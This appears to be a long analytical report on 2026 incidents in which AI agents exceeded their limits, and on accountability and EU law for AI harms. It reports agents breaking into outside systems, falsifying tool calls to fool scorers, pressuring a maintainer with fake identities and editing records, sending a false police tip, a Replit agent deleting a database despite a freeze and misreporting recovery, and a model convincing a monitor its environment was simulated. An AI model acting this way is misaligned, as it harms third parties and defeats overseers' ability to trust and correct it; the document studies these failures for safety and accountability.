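About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the company's production workers, which process users' datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. Activity fell early on 12 July because a large group of agents stopped at once. Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected outside process probably killed them. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, six days before the alert that led OpenAI to act.

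That alert arrived at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as access credentials, and created another administrator account. OpenAI still hadn't linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face.

The two companies each had records the other needed, and they found the connection when they compared evidence on 20 July. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

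OpenAI believed it had stopped all work with that family of models by 23 July, but found another copy in use on 29 July. It is now building a tool that will let staff halt tests by task, agent or type of work. Anyone with permission to stop a run also needs a quick way to find every copy of it.

### How far the records can be trusted

Wijk and colleagues could reconstruct the attack because OpenAI had kept extensive records. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries, and estimate that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Most transcripts were missing small pieces, and none gave the time of each action, so the investigators had to estimate the times.

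At least 96 transcripts contained the falsified tool calls mentioned earlier. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests meant to deceive an automated scorer, not a person. More careful forgeries would have been harder to spot. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. This claim is hard to reconcile with the falsified entries in the transcripts it gave the investigators, unless the monitors read a different copy.

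Nobody could have read all this material in the six days available. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse it, although that model was one of the two involved in the attack. The model produced well over a thousand pages and was often unreliable. The researchers noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out.

Their findings are good evidence that the warning signs were in the records, but they can't show whether the June decision was reasonable. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded assessing the effectiveness of the company's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation.

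### Anthropic's search through old transcripts

OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own hacking tests for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company stopped all these tests on the first day of the search and had found three incidents by the second. In six of the 141,006 runs searched, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April.

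Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access. A misconfiguration at Irregular, the outside company that built the tests, had left the connection open, and neither company knew. Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, which left plenty of time to intervene. Anthropic accepts that watching the logs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner. In the spring it had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and built more monitoring for its internal agents, but it concedes that this effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

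In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code registry, and 15 outside systems installed it. The registry's own security systems removed the software within about an hour. Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new software to inspect it, but one of the systems leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a real database.

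The first search also missed an incident because the AI agent used to find the relevant transcripts overlooked a set of runs with internet access. Anthropic found the incident in August, while collecting material for METR. It dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

The January run contained an unusually clear warning. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable and could not finish the task, so it tried to abort, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's software. The model tried to quit seven more times during the run, and also broke into a third party's system. A rule that alerts somebody when an agent repeatedly tries to quit would have been very easy to write.

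Anthropic then ran the wider search described earlier, in which Claude reviewed 9.2 million flagged transcripts out of 481 million and found nothing else as serious. This result is reassuring about break-ins over the internet, but it is weaker evidence about harm that leaves no sign of internet access or that Claude might misjudge when reading another Claude model's work.

Outsiders still can't tell whether anyone at Anthropic had an earlier chance to act. The Office of Rep. Casar complains that the company has not answered whether anyone saw unusual activity before 23 July, whether it collected network logs from the tests, or who was responsible for reading them. METR has an agreement to investigate all four incidents, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

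### One hour at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, responded fastest of the four. On the morning of 28 July, its security staff received an alert about unusual data transfers from a test system. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines.

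AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. Staff identified 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. An alert led them to one of these runs, and they found the other nine by scanning and reading the remaining transcripts. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs.

The agent that proposed the malicious change had created false identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer still rejected the code. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases harm had been only narrowly avoided and that this had depended on people's vigilance.

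AISI acted quickly on 28 July, but the alert came late, as the unsanctioned actions had started on 25 July. General network monitoring caught them. The test itself had no monitoring for agents that strayed outside the exercise.

OpenAI's disclosure had also been public for four days when those actions began. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. It had judged that risk acceptable for earlier models, and admits that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". It is easy to treat another organisation's warning as irrelevant, particularly when the details differ. OpenAI's agents had broken out of a closed environment, whereas AISI's had an open connection from the start.

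### A false tip to the police

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. It claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. The police system marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the homicide investigators. The police have not explained why the system marked it as spam.

Anthropic had the model invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, according to the company's report, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms.

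Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October, nine days after that. The police called the delay "unacceptable". In July, Anthropic had taken three days to notify the organisations its models had broken into.

This would have been a hard case for most of the monitors in the other incidents. The agent did not break into anything, and its task was to use webpages, so internet access would not have made the run stand out. A rule at the tool layer that held every form submission for approval could have caught it. A monitor would have had to notice that this form went to the police and that its claim was invented.

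### Where the warnings failed

| | Recording | Coverage | Interpretation | Authority to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mostly good, with gaps and some false entries | Security alerts worked, but no monitor read the agents' reasoning | Failed in May, June and early July | Staff advised against a stop in June and restarted too soon in July |
| Anthropic's hacking tests | Transcripts survived; network logs uncertain | Failed, for over six months in the oldest case | Anthropic later withdrew its first explanation | Tests stopped on the first day of the search |
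| AISI | Transcripts survived | No monitor on the test itself for three days | Correct, and fast | All runs stopped within an hour |
| Philadelphia tip | Good enough to find the tip later | Failed for 72 days | No published sign of an error | No live run left to stop; nine days to tell the police |

Recording was the smallest problem. Better logs might have shortened the investigations, but on the published evidence they would not have prevented any of the four incidents, because the existing logs already contained the warning signs. Coverage failed to some degree in all four incidents.

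That gives some support to the case for recording less, since transcripts that nobody reads give a company little protection. But keeping them for a long time clearly helped afterwards. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after 30 days, it would have lost the records of the January run, the April runs and the false tip before anyone thought to look.

The AISI and OpenAI incidents offer the best comparison of how authority to stop a test was used. Both organisations received an alert from a general security tool and quickly traced it to a hacking test. AISI ended its test, while OpenAI let its test continue. AISI's decision was easier because its staff could see an attack on a real public project. The OpenAI staff on 27 June saw strange behaviour inside their own network, and stopping the test would have meant losing results with no visible victim to justify the loss. A company that waits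 until it can identify a victim will usually stop a test too late.

People and systems outside these organisations often limited the damage. Hugging Face shut the agents out, the code registry removed the malicious software, the maintainer refused the change, and a spam filter caught the tip. None of them needed the agents' transcripts, because they could act on what reached them, much as the payment company in the refund example could refuse a transfer. But a deployer can't rely on outsiders to do this, since two of the organisations Anthropic's models broke into had noticed nothing.

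### What the monitors would have caught

Anthropic later ran several of its monitors on the transcripts of its first three incidents. The percentages are the share of the model's turns or actions that each monitor flagged or would have blocked.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers, reading only the actions | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |
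| Claude Code's auto mode | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Monitor that reads transcripts afterwards, with the model's reasoning | About 1% | About 50% during the attack | Flagged, once the model had written about the harm |
| The same monitor, without the reasoning | About 50% | Not given | Nothing flagged |

The monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards missed the most serious case, the malicious software, because it accepted as true Mythos 5's statements that its environment was simulated. When Mythos 5's reasoning was removed from the transcripts, the monitor flagged about half the actions.

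Removing the reasoning from every transcript would have made the monitor miss the incident involving the internal research model. That model eventually realised that it had broken into a real company's system, wrote this down and stopped, and the monitor caught the incident only because of what the model wrote. A company that used only one version of the monitor, with or without the reasoning, would therefore have missed one of the two incidents. Running both versions and investigating a flag from either would have caught both, but would also have produced more false alarms.

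Auto mode did badly on the research model for a different reason. Anthropic had instructed it not to block the normal activities of a hacking exercise, and this run closely resembled one. Such a monitor needs that exception to be usable in a hacking test, but the exception can also let a real attack through.

A block doesn't necessarily end an attack. In a limited number of reruns, Opus 4.7 generally gave up on the real target after auto mode blocked it, but Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again. Anthropic also tried reminding Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch. The model stopped at once in 90% of reruns when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in only 40% when it had taken three turns since the reminder. Ending such an agent's run and calling a person is much safer than warning it and letting it continue.

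In OpenAI's tests, the auto-review feature of its coding agent would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run, though OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary. It also says the reasoning monitor it now uses would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

### The advantage of hindsight

All these tests are limited because the testers already knew the transcripts contained an attack. A useful monitor must also avoid false alarms during the thousands of runs in which nothing goes wrong, and the published results provide little evidence on whether these monitors do.

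Anthropic's cyber classifiers reacted within the first 7,000 tokens of each transcript, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. They would have stopped the honest runs as well, so Anthropic doesn't use them in these tests. The filters on OpenAI's public products would also have flagged the hacking test's intended work as unsafe. Anthropic reports that its new live monitor, which can end a task, catches the incidents reliably, but Anthropic built the monitor after studying them.

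False alarms would have been a bigger problem for Anthropic than for OpenAI. Only six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search contained a known attack. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of the others would have produced about 1,410 false alerts, making the six real attacks hard to find. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them were using the message board. Its monitor could have missed most of those 1,200 and still raised the alarm. OpenAI's claim about an early warning is therefore quite believable, even allowing for hindsight.

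It is less certain that the warning would have led to a stop. The on-call staff in June had an alert and an explanation of its source, and they knew about the message board, but they let the test continue. The June alert was accurate, so OpenAI's new 30-minute rule should have required a pause. But someone who had just traced the scan to OpenAI's own hacking test could easily have called the alert a false alarm.

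## Who is accountable when the block sits at each layer

Where a block sits affects who gets the blame when it fails, and the person blamed may have had little chance of preventing the harm. The OpenAI staff who let the hacking test continue on 27 June could easily take the blame for the attack on Hugging Face, but other people had set up the test without filters or a monitor on the agents' reasoning.

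### Four meanings of "responsible"

A person can cause a harm, fail to prevent it, owe an explanation for it, or owe compensation. In the refund example, the thief caused the loss of the 4,800 euros, and the supervisor could have prevented it by phoning the customer. The shop owes the customer an explanation even if no employee did anything wrong. It probably still owes the customer the refund, because it paid the money to somebody else.

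The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often confuse responsibility with liability, and that looking only at who must pay hides other useful parts of responsibility. An explanation can matter by itself, and a state can ask for one without having lost money. After the attack on Hugging Face, 15 US states demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

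*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) describes accountability as a relationship in which one party has to explain itself to a forum, such as a court, a regulator or the person harmed. The forum can judge the explanation and may impose a penalty. It may choose a party that did not cause the harm because that party has the money, holds a senior position or can explain what happened. The shop fits that description even if its provider was at fault.

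### How blame disappears or lands on the wrong person

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in a society that relies on computers. The best known is the problem of many hands, which is that when many people contribute to a harm, it is hard to trace it to any one of them. The others are that developers may treat bugs as unavoidable and so nobody's fault, that people blame the computer as if it were a moral agent, and that software companies keep ownership of their products while their terms of service disclaim liability for what the products do.

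*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest human operator in an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had limited control over. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open and cooling water was draining away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. They had no direct gauge for the water in the steam generator tank, so they had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. Managers had known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe and kept the reactor running. Newspapers mostly blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that this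 account leaves out the people who designed the control room and ran the plant.

In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) examine accountability among companies that depend on each other, rather than among people inside one organisation. A model provider, a cloud company and a shop may together produce one refund, yet each can usually see only one or two steps along the chain. The researchers call this limit the accountability horizon. Because of it, the provider doesn't know how the shop uses the model, and the shop doesn't know how the provider built and tested it. The companies also have unequal power. A large provider can change or withdraw its service at will and disclaim liability in its contracts, while a small customer can only accept the terms or leave.

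### One refund, three failed blocks

The thief could get the 4,800 euros in three ways. In the first, a wrong setting has switched off the provider's fraud filter, which should have detected the same message at forty shops. In the second, the shop's policy service is down, and the gate lets the call run because nobody changed the supplier's default. In the third, the gate holds the refund, but the supervisor approves it without phoning anyone.

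| | Interface: filter off | Tool: gate open by default | Workflow: approval without a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the rule? | The provider | The supplier chose the default, and the shop kept it | The shop's managers |
| Who could see the danger? | The provider, across all forty shops | Whoever set up or tested the gate | The supervisor, if the screen showed the new account |
| Who holds the record? | The provider for the filter, the shop for the message | The shop, if its software logged the gap | The shop |
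| Who has to answer? | The shop to the customer, then the provider to the shop | The shop to the customer, then perhaps the supplier to the shop | The shop to the customer, and the supervisor to a manager |

The customer complains to the shop whichever layer the block sits at. The layer affects whom the shop can turn to afterwards and whether it has the evidence to do so. The shop is in the weakest position when the provider's filter fails, because the provider holds the record of its own mistake.

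### The interface: OpenAI and the state attorneys general

ChatGPT has a shorter supply chain than the shop's agent, since OpenAI both develops the model and runs the product. Even so, the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), the first lawsuit by a US state against OpenAI, names five OpenAI companies and describes a role for each. One publishes the rules for the models' behaviour, another manages the subscriptions and a third owns the intellectual property. The complaint also names Sam Altman, the chief executive, and alleges that he personally chose which ChatGPT features went live.

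Florida's claims include product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). The state argues that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe for teenagers without giving parents a way to supervise them. It says parents receive alerts only if the family has linked its accounts, and then only in limited situations. A missing alert of this kind is a failed escalation at the interface, where only OpenAI could have seen the conversation.

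Eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October. They accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about known risks and seek changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Iowa's petition also accuses the company of failing to provide proper warnings or restrictions, particularly for minors, according to Opsahl's *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (2026).

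OpenAI answered that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It added that "no system can be perfect" and that policy should cover the entire industry. The remark about perfection comes close to Nissenbaum's barrier of unavoidable bugs. But listing specific safeguards is a better defence than saying only that no system is perfect, and OpenAI's records should show how often those safeguards worked.

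British Columbia's lawsuit over the Tumbler Ridge shooting alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the police about the attacker's account and that the company's leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). No court has tested the allegation. If it is true, the problem of many hands is a poor excuse, because a small group had both the facts and the power to act on them.

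OpenAI had already asked the court to dismiss dozens of related claims by victims and families, arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia. It said, among other reasons, that the shooting involves the province's police, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. Although OpenAI was arguing about where to hold a trial, its list also includes others who might share the blame. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, replied that the decision not to report the account happened in the United States.

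OpenAI held the record, and Sharma said the company had refused to share the conversations with the province. The families had to wait until December, almost ten months after the shooting, for a judge to order the release of most of the conversations. The attacker caused the deaths, and a court may or may not find that OpenAI owes compensation, but the families needed an explanation regardless.

### Air Canada and its chatbot

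A deployer can also fail at the interface. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. It told Moffatt to book and then apply for the reduction within 90 days. The chatbot linked to the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow refunds for trips already taken, and Air Canada refused to pay.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, the airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot, and pointed out that the correct policy was on its website. The tribunal called the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to trust one part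 of its website more than another. It ordered Air Canada to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

The tribunal held Air Canada responsible for the false answer because it had put the chatbot in front of customers. The tribunal didn't need to work out who had built the chatbot or why it gave that answer, which is a simple way around the problem of many hands. But if a supplier's error was the cause, Air Canada would have had to recover the money from the supplier separately.

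The best evidence in the case was a screenshot that Moffatt had kept. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. A customer without a screenshot would have had a much harder time, and few people screenshot a conversation that seems to have gone well. The decision came from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts, but ComplexDiscovery uses it to argue more broadly that handing work to an agent "transfers the work but not the duty".

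### The tool: Replit's agent and a deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without permission. The agent still deleted the app's production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then wrongly told Lemkin that it couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it with Replit's rollback feature.

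Lemkin complained that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, largely agreed. He called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never be possible. The company promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, started separating development databases from production ones automatically, and announced a mode in which the agent can plan without changing anything.

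The agent said it had "panicked", and many reports repeated the word. A reader could easily conclude that the agent was to blame, an example of what Nissenbaum calls the computer as scapegoat, one of her barriers to accountability. Masad's response was more useful because he identified a missing block and the company that could add it. Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction in the prompt, which the agent could ignore.

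Replit was the obvious party to hold accountable because it supplied the agent, the tools and the database connection. In many deployments, different parties control these. Kainan and Hershman treat keeping an agent to its task as the customer's job because the model provider doesn't choose the tools, credentials or gate in the customer's system. That is fair to a shop that connected the agent to its payment system itself, but it would have been unfair to Lemkin, who couldn't put a gate inside Replit's product.

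When the shop's gate lets the refund through by default, the supplier and the shop share the blame more evenly. The supplier chose a risky default, and the shop could have changed the setting. Most of the responsibility is the shop's if the supplier explained the setting clearly, but the supplier should share the loss if it only mentioned the setting deep in a manual.

### The workflow: Amazon's Kiro and the missing second approver

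The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption to one of the company's cloud services in December 2025. According to the newspaper's sources inside Amazon, engineers had let the agent fix a problem, and it deleted and recreated the environment it was working on. The engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval, which such a change would normally require. The newspaper also reported another outage involving a different Amazon AI tool.

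Amazon published a rebuttal blaming "user error", specifically a misconfigured access role, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The company said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. It added that the incident affected only a tool for viewing cloud costs, in one region, and that no customer had asked about it. It called the report of a second outage false.

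The two versions agree that an agent took a destructive action with an engineer's permissions and that no second person had to approve it. They disagree mainly about what to call the cause. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to prefer "user error", and an engineer who used the permissions the company had provided plausibly fits Elish's crumple zone. But Amazon's explanation could be correct, since an agent with narrower permissions couldn't have deleted the environment.

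Amazon's fix is better evidence of who was accountable than the label given to the incident. Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to production systems, a workflow change that no individual engineer could have made, so the company could have prevented whatever the engineer did wrong.

The same test applies to the shop's supervisor. A supervisor who has the account history on the screen, time for a phone call and a manager who accepts delays deserves some blame for skipping the call. But if the supervisor had half a minute and the screen hid the new account, they had little more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. ComplexDiscovery proposes for debate that a human in the loop is "an allocation of blame before it is a control". That will be true of many approval desks, given how few dangerous requests people catch in tests. Earlier steps can also be at fault. Kaptein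 and colleagues note that a violation may have happened before a request reaches the approver.

### The new Product Liability Directive

In these disputes, the party under criticism usually had the best records. The EU's new Product Liability Directive is meant to correct that imbalance for people who suffer certain kinds of harm. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly includes software, including AI systems. The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

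Suppose a chatbot tells someone in Lyon to take a dangerous dose of a medicine, and the person ends up in hospital and sues the provider. If screenshots and medical records make the claim plausible, the court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence it holds, such as the model version, the filter's status that day and the results of safety tests. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The provider can also ask for evidence from the claimant.

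If the provider fails to disclose what the court ordered, the court must presume that the product was defective. The claimant must still prove the injury. The court also presumes the causal link if the product is defective and the injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. If a case is so technical that the claimant faces excessive difficulties even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The provider may rebut any of these presumptions.

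Two other rules deal with the supply chain. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies then divide it among themselves. A company also can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person. For injured people, these rules address much of the problem Cobbe and colleagues describe with providers that disclaim responsibility.

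However, the directive would not have helped the victims in most of the disputes above, even if they had happened in the EU after the deadline. It compensates individuals for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data they don't use for work. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as the 4,800 euros and Moffatt's fare, or the loss of professional data, such as Lemkin's database. The claims about teenagers and ChatGPT involve harms much closer to those it covers.

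It also focuses on manufacturers, which usually means the provider of a finished AI system rather than a shop that uses it. But a shop that builds its own agent around somebody else's model may count as the agent's manufacturer, with the model as a component. The more a deployer customises its agent, the more carefully it should keep its own records.

### The incentive to keep logs

The directive makes it pointless for a provider to hide a bad log. The provider may lose the case if it discloses the log, but withholding the log creates a presumption against the provider and leaves it with less evidence to rebut that presumption. A good log, such as one that shows the filter working and the chatbot refusing to give a dose, could win the case.

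The incentive is weaker for logs that don't exist. A court can order a company to disclose only evidence at its disposal, so a company that never recorded the conversation, or lawfully deleted it after 30 days, hasn't withheld anything. An essay in ComplexDiscovery argues that an organisation that shortens its retention period chooses, among other things, "to have fewer records to produce". In the exchange that follows, the essay's imaginary tutor rightly rejects its assumption about motive, because companies also delete data to protect privacy and save money. But a company that suspects its product is unsafe has another reason to delete data early.

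The directive closes part of this gap by requiring courts to presume a defect if a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Its introduction gives the example of a product without the logging function that the law requires. Once the AI Act's logging duties for high-risk systems apply, a provider that ignores them will risk this presumption as well as a fine. For other systems, a company that kept no records may still face a claimant who only has to show that a defect is likely, and it will have little evidence to offer in reply.

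On balance, providers should keep more evidence about their systems, but not necessarily more of their users' words. An injured person generally has three years to bring a claim after learning of the damage, the defect and the company responsible, and claims can arise up to ten years after the product went on the market. Keeping every conversation for that long would be hard to justify under the GDPR. Providers can instead record which version was live, whether its filters were running and how it performed in tests. These records contain little personal data and cost very little to keep for ten years.

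### Whether several blocks leave nobody responsible

If a shop installs blocks at all three layers, those responsible for each layer could also blame another. The provider can say the shop had its own limits, the supplier of the gate can say a person was supposed to check, and the supervisor can say the software had let the request through. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) calls this "accountability fragmentation". It explains that companies often keep knowledge of risks to themselves, probably for commercial reasons, and that some risks appear only when several companies' products work together.

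The named disputes give this worry only limited support. In the cases involving OpenAI, Air Canada, Replit and Amazon, it was clear which company to ask, and the hard part was getting the facts or agreeing on the cause. But these cases are a biased sample, because a dispute with no obvious defendant is less likely to reach a court or a newspaper.

Divided responsibility seems to do more damage before harm occurs than after. At OpenAI, for example, the incident leaders didn't learn in time about the message board that other staff had seen. Adding another block can make this problem worse if the people responsible for the other blocks become less careful as a result.

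The usual reply is to give every block a named owner and link the records. Kainan and Hershman's format does this for code by requiring each record to name an accountable user and identify the commit that the agent's sessions produced. Naming human reviewers is optional. The shop could also use the case number that links its own log entries for the provider's alert. An investigator could then see which block failed without relying on anyone involved to admit it.

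Naming an owner in a record can also create a crumple zone in advance, by setting someone up to take the blame for failures they couldn't control. If the supervisor is the named owner of the approval step but can't change the screen or the time allowed, anyone relying on the record will blame the wrong person every time. The owner should be whoever can change the rule, here the manager who designed the approval process.

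Linking records between companies is harder. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that researchers have documented relatively little about which organisations depend on which. Cobbe and colleagues write that companies may not know whom they will have to answer to, and therefore what information to keep. If the provider's records don't include the case number, tracing the case won't show that the provider's filter was off.

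Some lawyers would make a business pay for harm without anyone having to prove who was careless. According to a review on Jotwell, a website about legal scholarship, the problem of many hands has already led to arguments for this approach, known as strict or enterprise liability. The customer would get their money back quickly, but the shop would still need the records to explain the theft and help prevent another.

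*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* would divide responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. Assessing this takes too long for a customer waiting for 4,800 euros, but it is a sensible way for companies to divide the cost afterwards. The shop could repay the customer at once, then recover a large share of the money from a provider whose filter had been off for months. It could claim less from a supplier if it had known about that supplier's risky default, and it should claim nothing from a supervisor who had half a minute to decide.

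Responsibility can stay clear with several blocks if one person also answers for the whole refund. At the shop this could be the head of customer service, as long as they can stop the agent, change the limits and demand answers from the provider. Without such a person, the owners of the three blocks might each show that their part worked as designed, even though the money went to the thief.

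## Which measures law and contracts make conditions of deployment

The EU's AI Act would not require the shop to appoint a head of customer service who is responsible for every refund and can stop the agent. It would also allow the shop to run the agent with no log, refund limit or supervisor. People who agree that these measures are useful still disagree about whether the law should require them.

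### The case for making them compulsory

A voluntary control is easy to give up when it interrupts work. The governance software that Shaw tested lets calls run by default when its decision service doesn't respond. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff let a hacking test continue when stopping it would have meant losing results. Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems only after an outage.

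The major AI developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) the California Legislature found that not every developer reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. It concluded that safety reporting had to be mandatory and standardised.

Competition adds to the pressure, because a rival that skips monitoring saves the computing power that OpenAI now spends on it. A legal requirement to monitor would remove that advantage. Anthropic argues similarly about the pace of AI development, saying that one company can put safety ahead of speed in its own decisions, but that guarding against a race to the bottom takes coordination between government and industry.

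### The case for proportionate rules

Opponents of blanket rules worry first about cost. The AI Act originally required every company that supplied or used AI to ensure its staff understood AI well enough. In July 2026 the EU replaced this with a weaker duty to help staff learn about it. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the original duty didn't suit every kind of company and was a particular burden on small ones.

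The main drawback of human approval is that it takes people's time. Kaptein and colleagues also warn that someone can lead an agent through a series of steps that each look harmless, so the person asked to approve the last one sees nothing wrong with it. They propose a policy that sets when to ask a person for approval and what to show them.

A company can also satisfy a rule without getting the protection the rule is meant to provide. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to do or check what. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes companies that point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. Better proof would name the reviewer and state what that person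 may decide, what should make them intervene and whom they escalate to.

Rules about AI can go out of date before they take effect. The IAPP article warned small companies about a deadline of 2 August 2026, but the EU moved the deadline six days before that date. California's law covers developers that train a model using more than $10^{26}$ calculations, and it states that less advanced models may one day need legislation too.

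These objections are much stronger against compulsory approval than against compulsory logging. A basic log takes very few resources to keep, while approval takes somebody's time on every request and, judging by the tests of human approvers, often adds little protection.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's main logging and oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and biometric identification, and, under Annex I, AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices and lifts. Issuing refunds isn't a listed use, so the shop's support agent is almost certainly outside these rules. If the shop also bought an agent to sort job applications and reject the weakest, that agent would be covered.

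The European Commission's *Article 12* would require the recruitment agent to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its life. Its logs would have to help people spot new risks or substantial changes, and help the provider and the shop monitor the agent in use. The article specifies exact fields only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result.

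Article 12 does not require systems to fail closed, so under that article alone, the agent could keep rejecting applicants while its log was down. A technical standard may eventually settle more of the detail. ComplexDiscovery reports that ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI logging, entered its final draft ballot on 28 August 2026.

activeMind.legal's *Article 19* requires the provider to keep the logs it controls, and paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires the same of the deployer. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Six months could be too short for recruitment, since an applicant who suspects discrimination a year later may find that the log is gone. Banks and other regulated financial institutions must keep the logs with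 the records that financial services law already requires.

The rules on human oversight also divide the work between the two companies. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs, with measures that match its risks and autonomy. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to override any output and halt the system safely with a stop button or a similar control.

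Article 26(2) requires the shop to assign overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, so a junior recruiter who isn't allowed to overrule the agent wouldn't be enough. If the shop has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, Article 26(5) requires it to suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay.

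Some of these duties are strict conditions of deployment. A provider must assess its system against Articles 12 and 14 before selling it, and a deployer must stop using it once the duty to suspend applies. But for most listed uses, the provider does the assessment itself. The European Union's new list of codes for outside assessors covers biometric systems and regulated products. Its entry for "Agentic AI" only describes what an assessor is competent to examine and adds no duties for agentic systems.

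### When the law requires a person's approval

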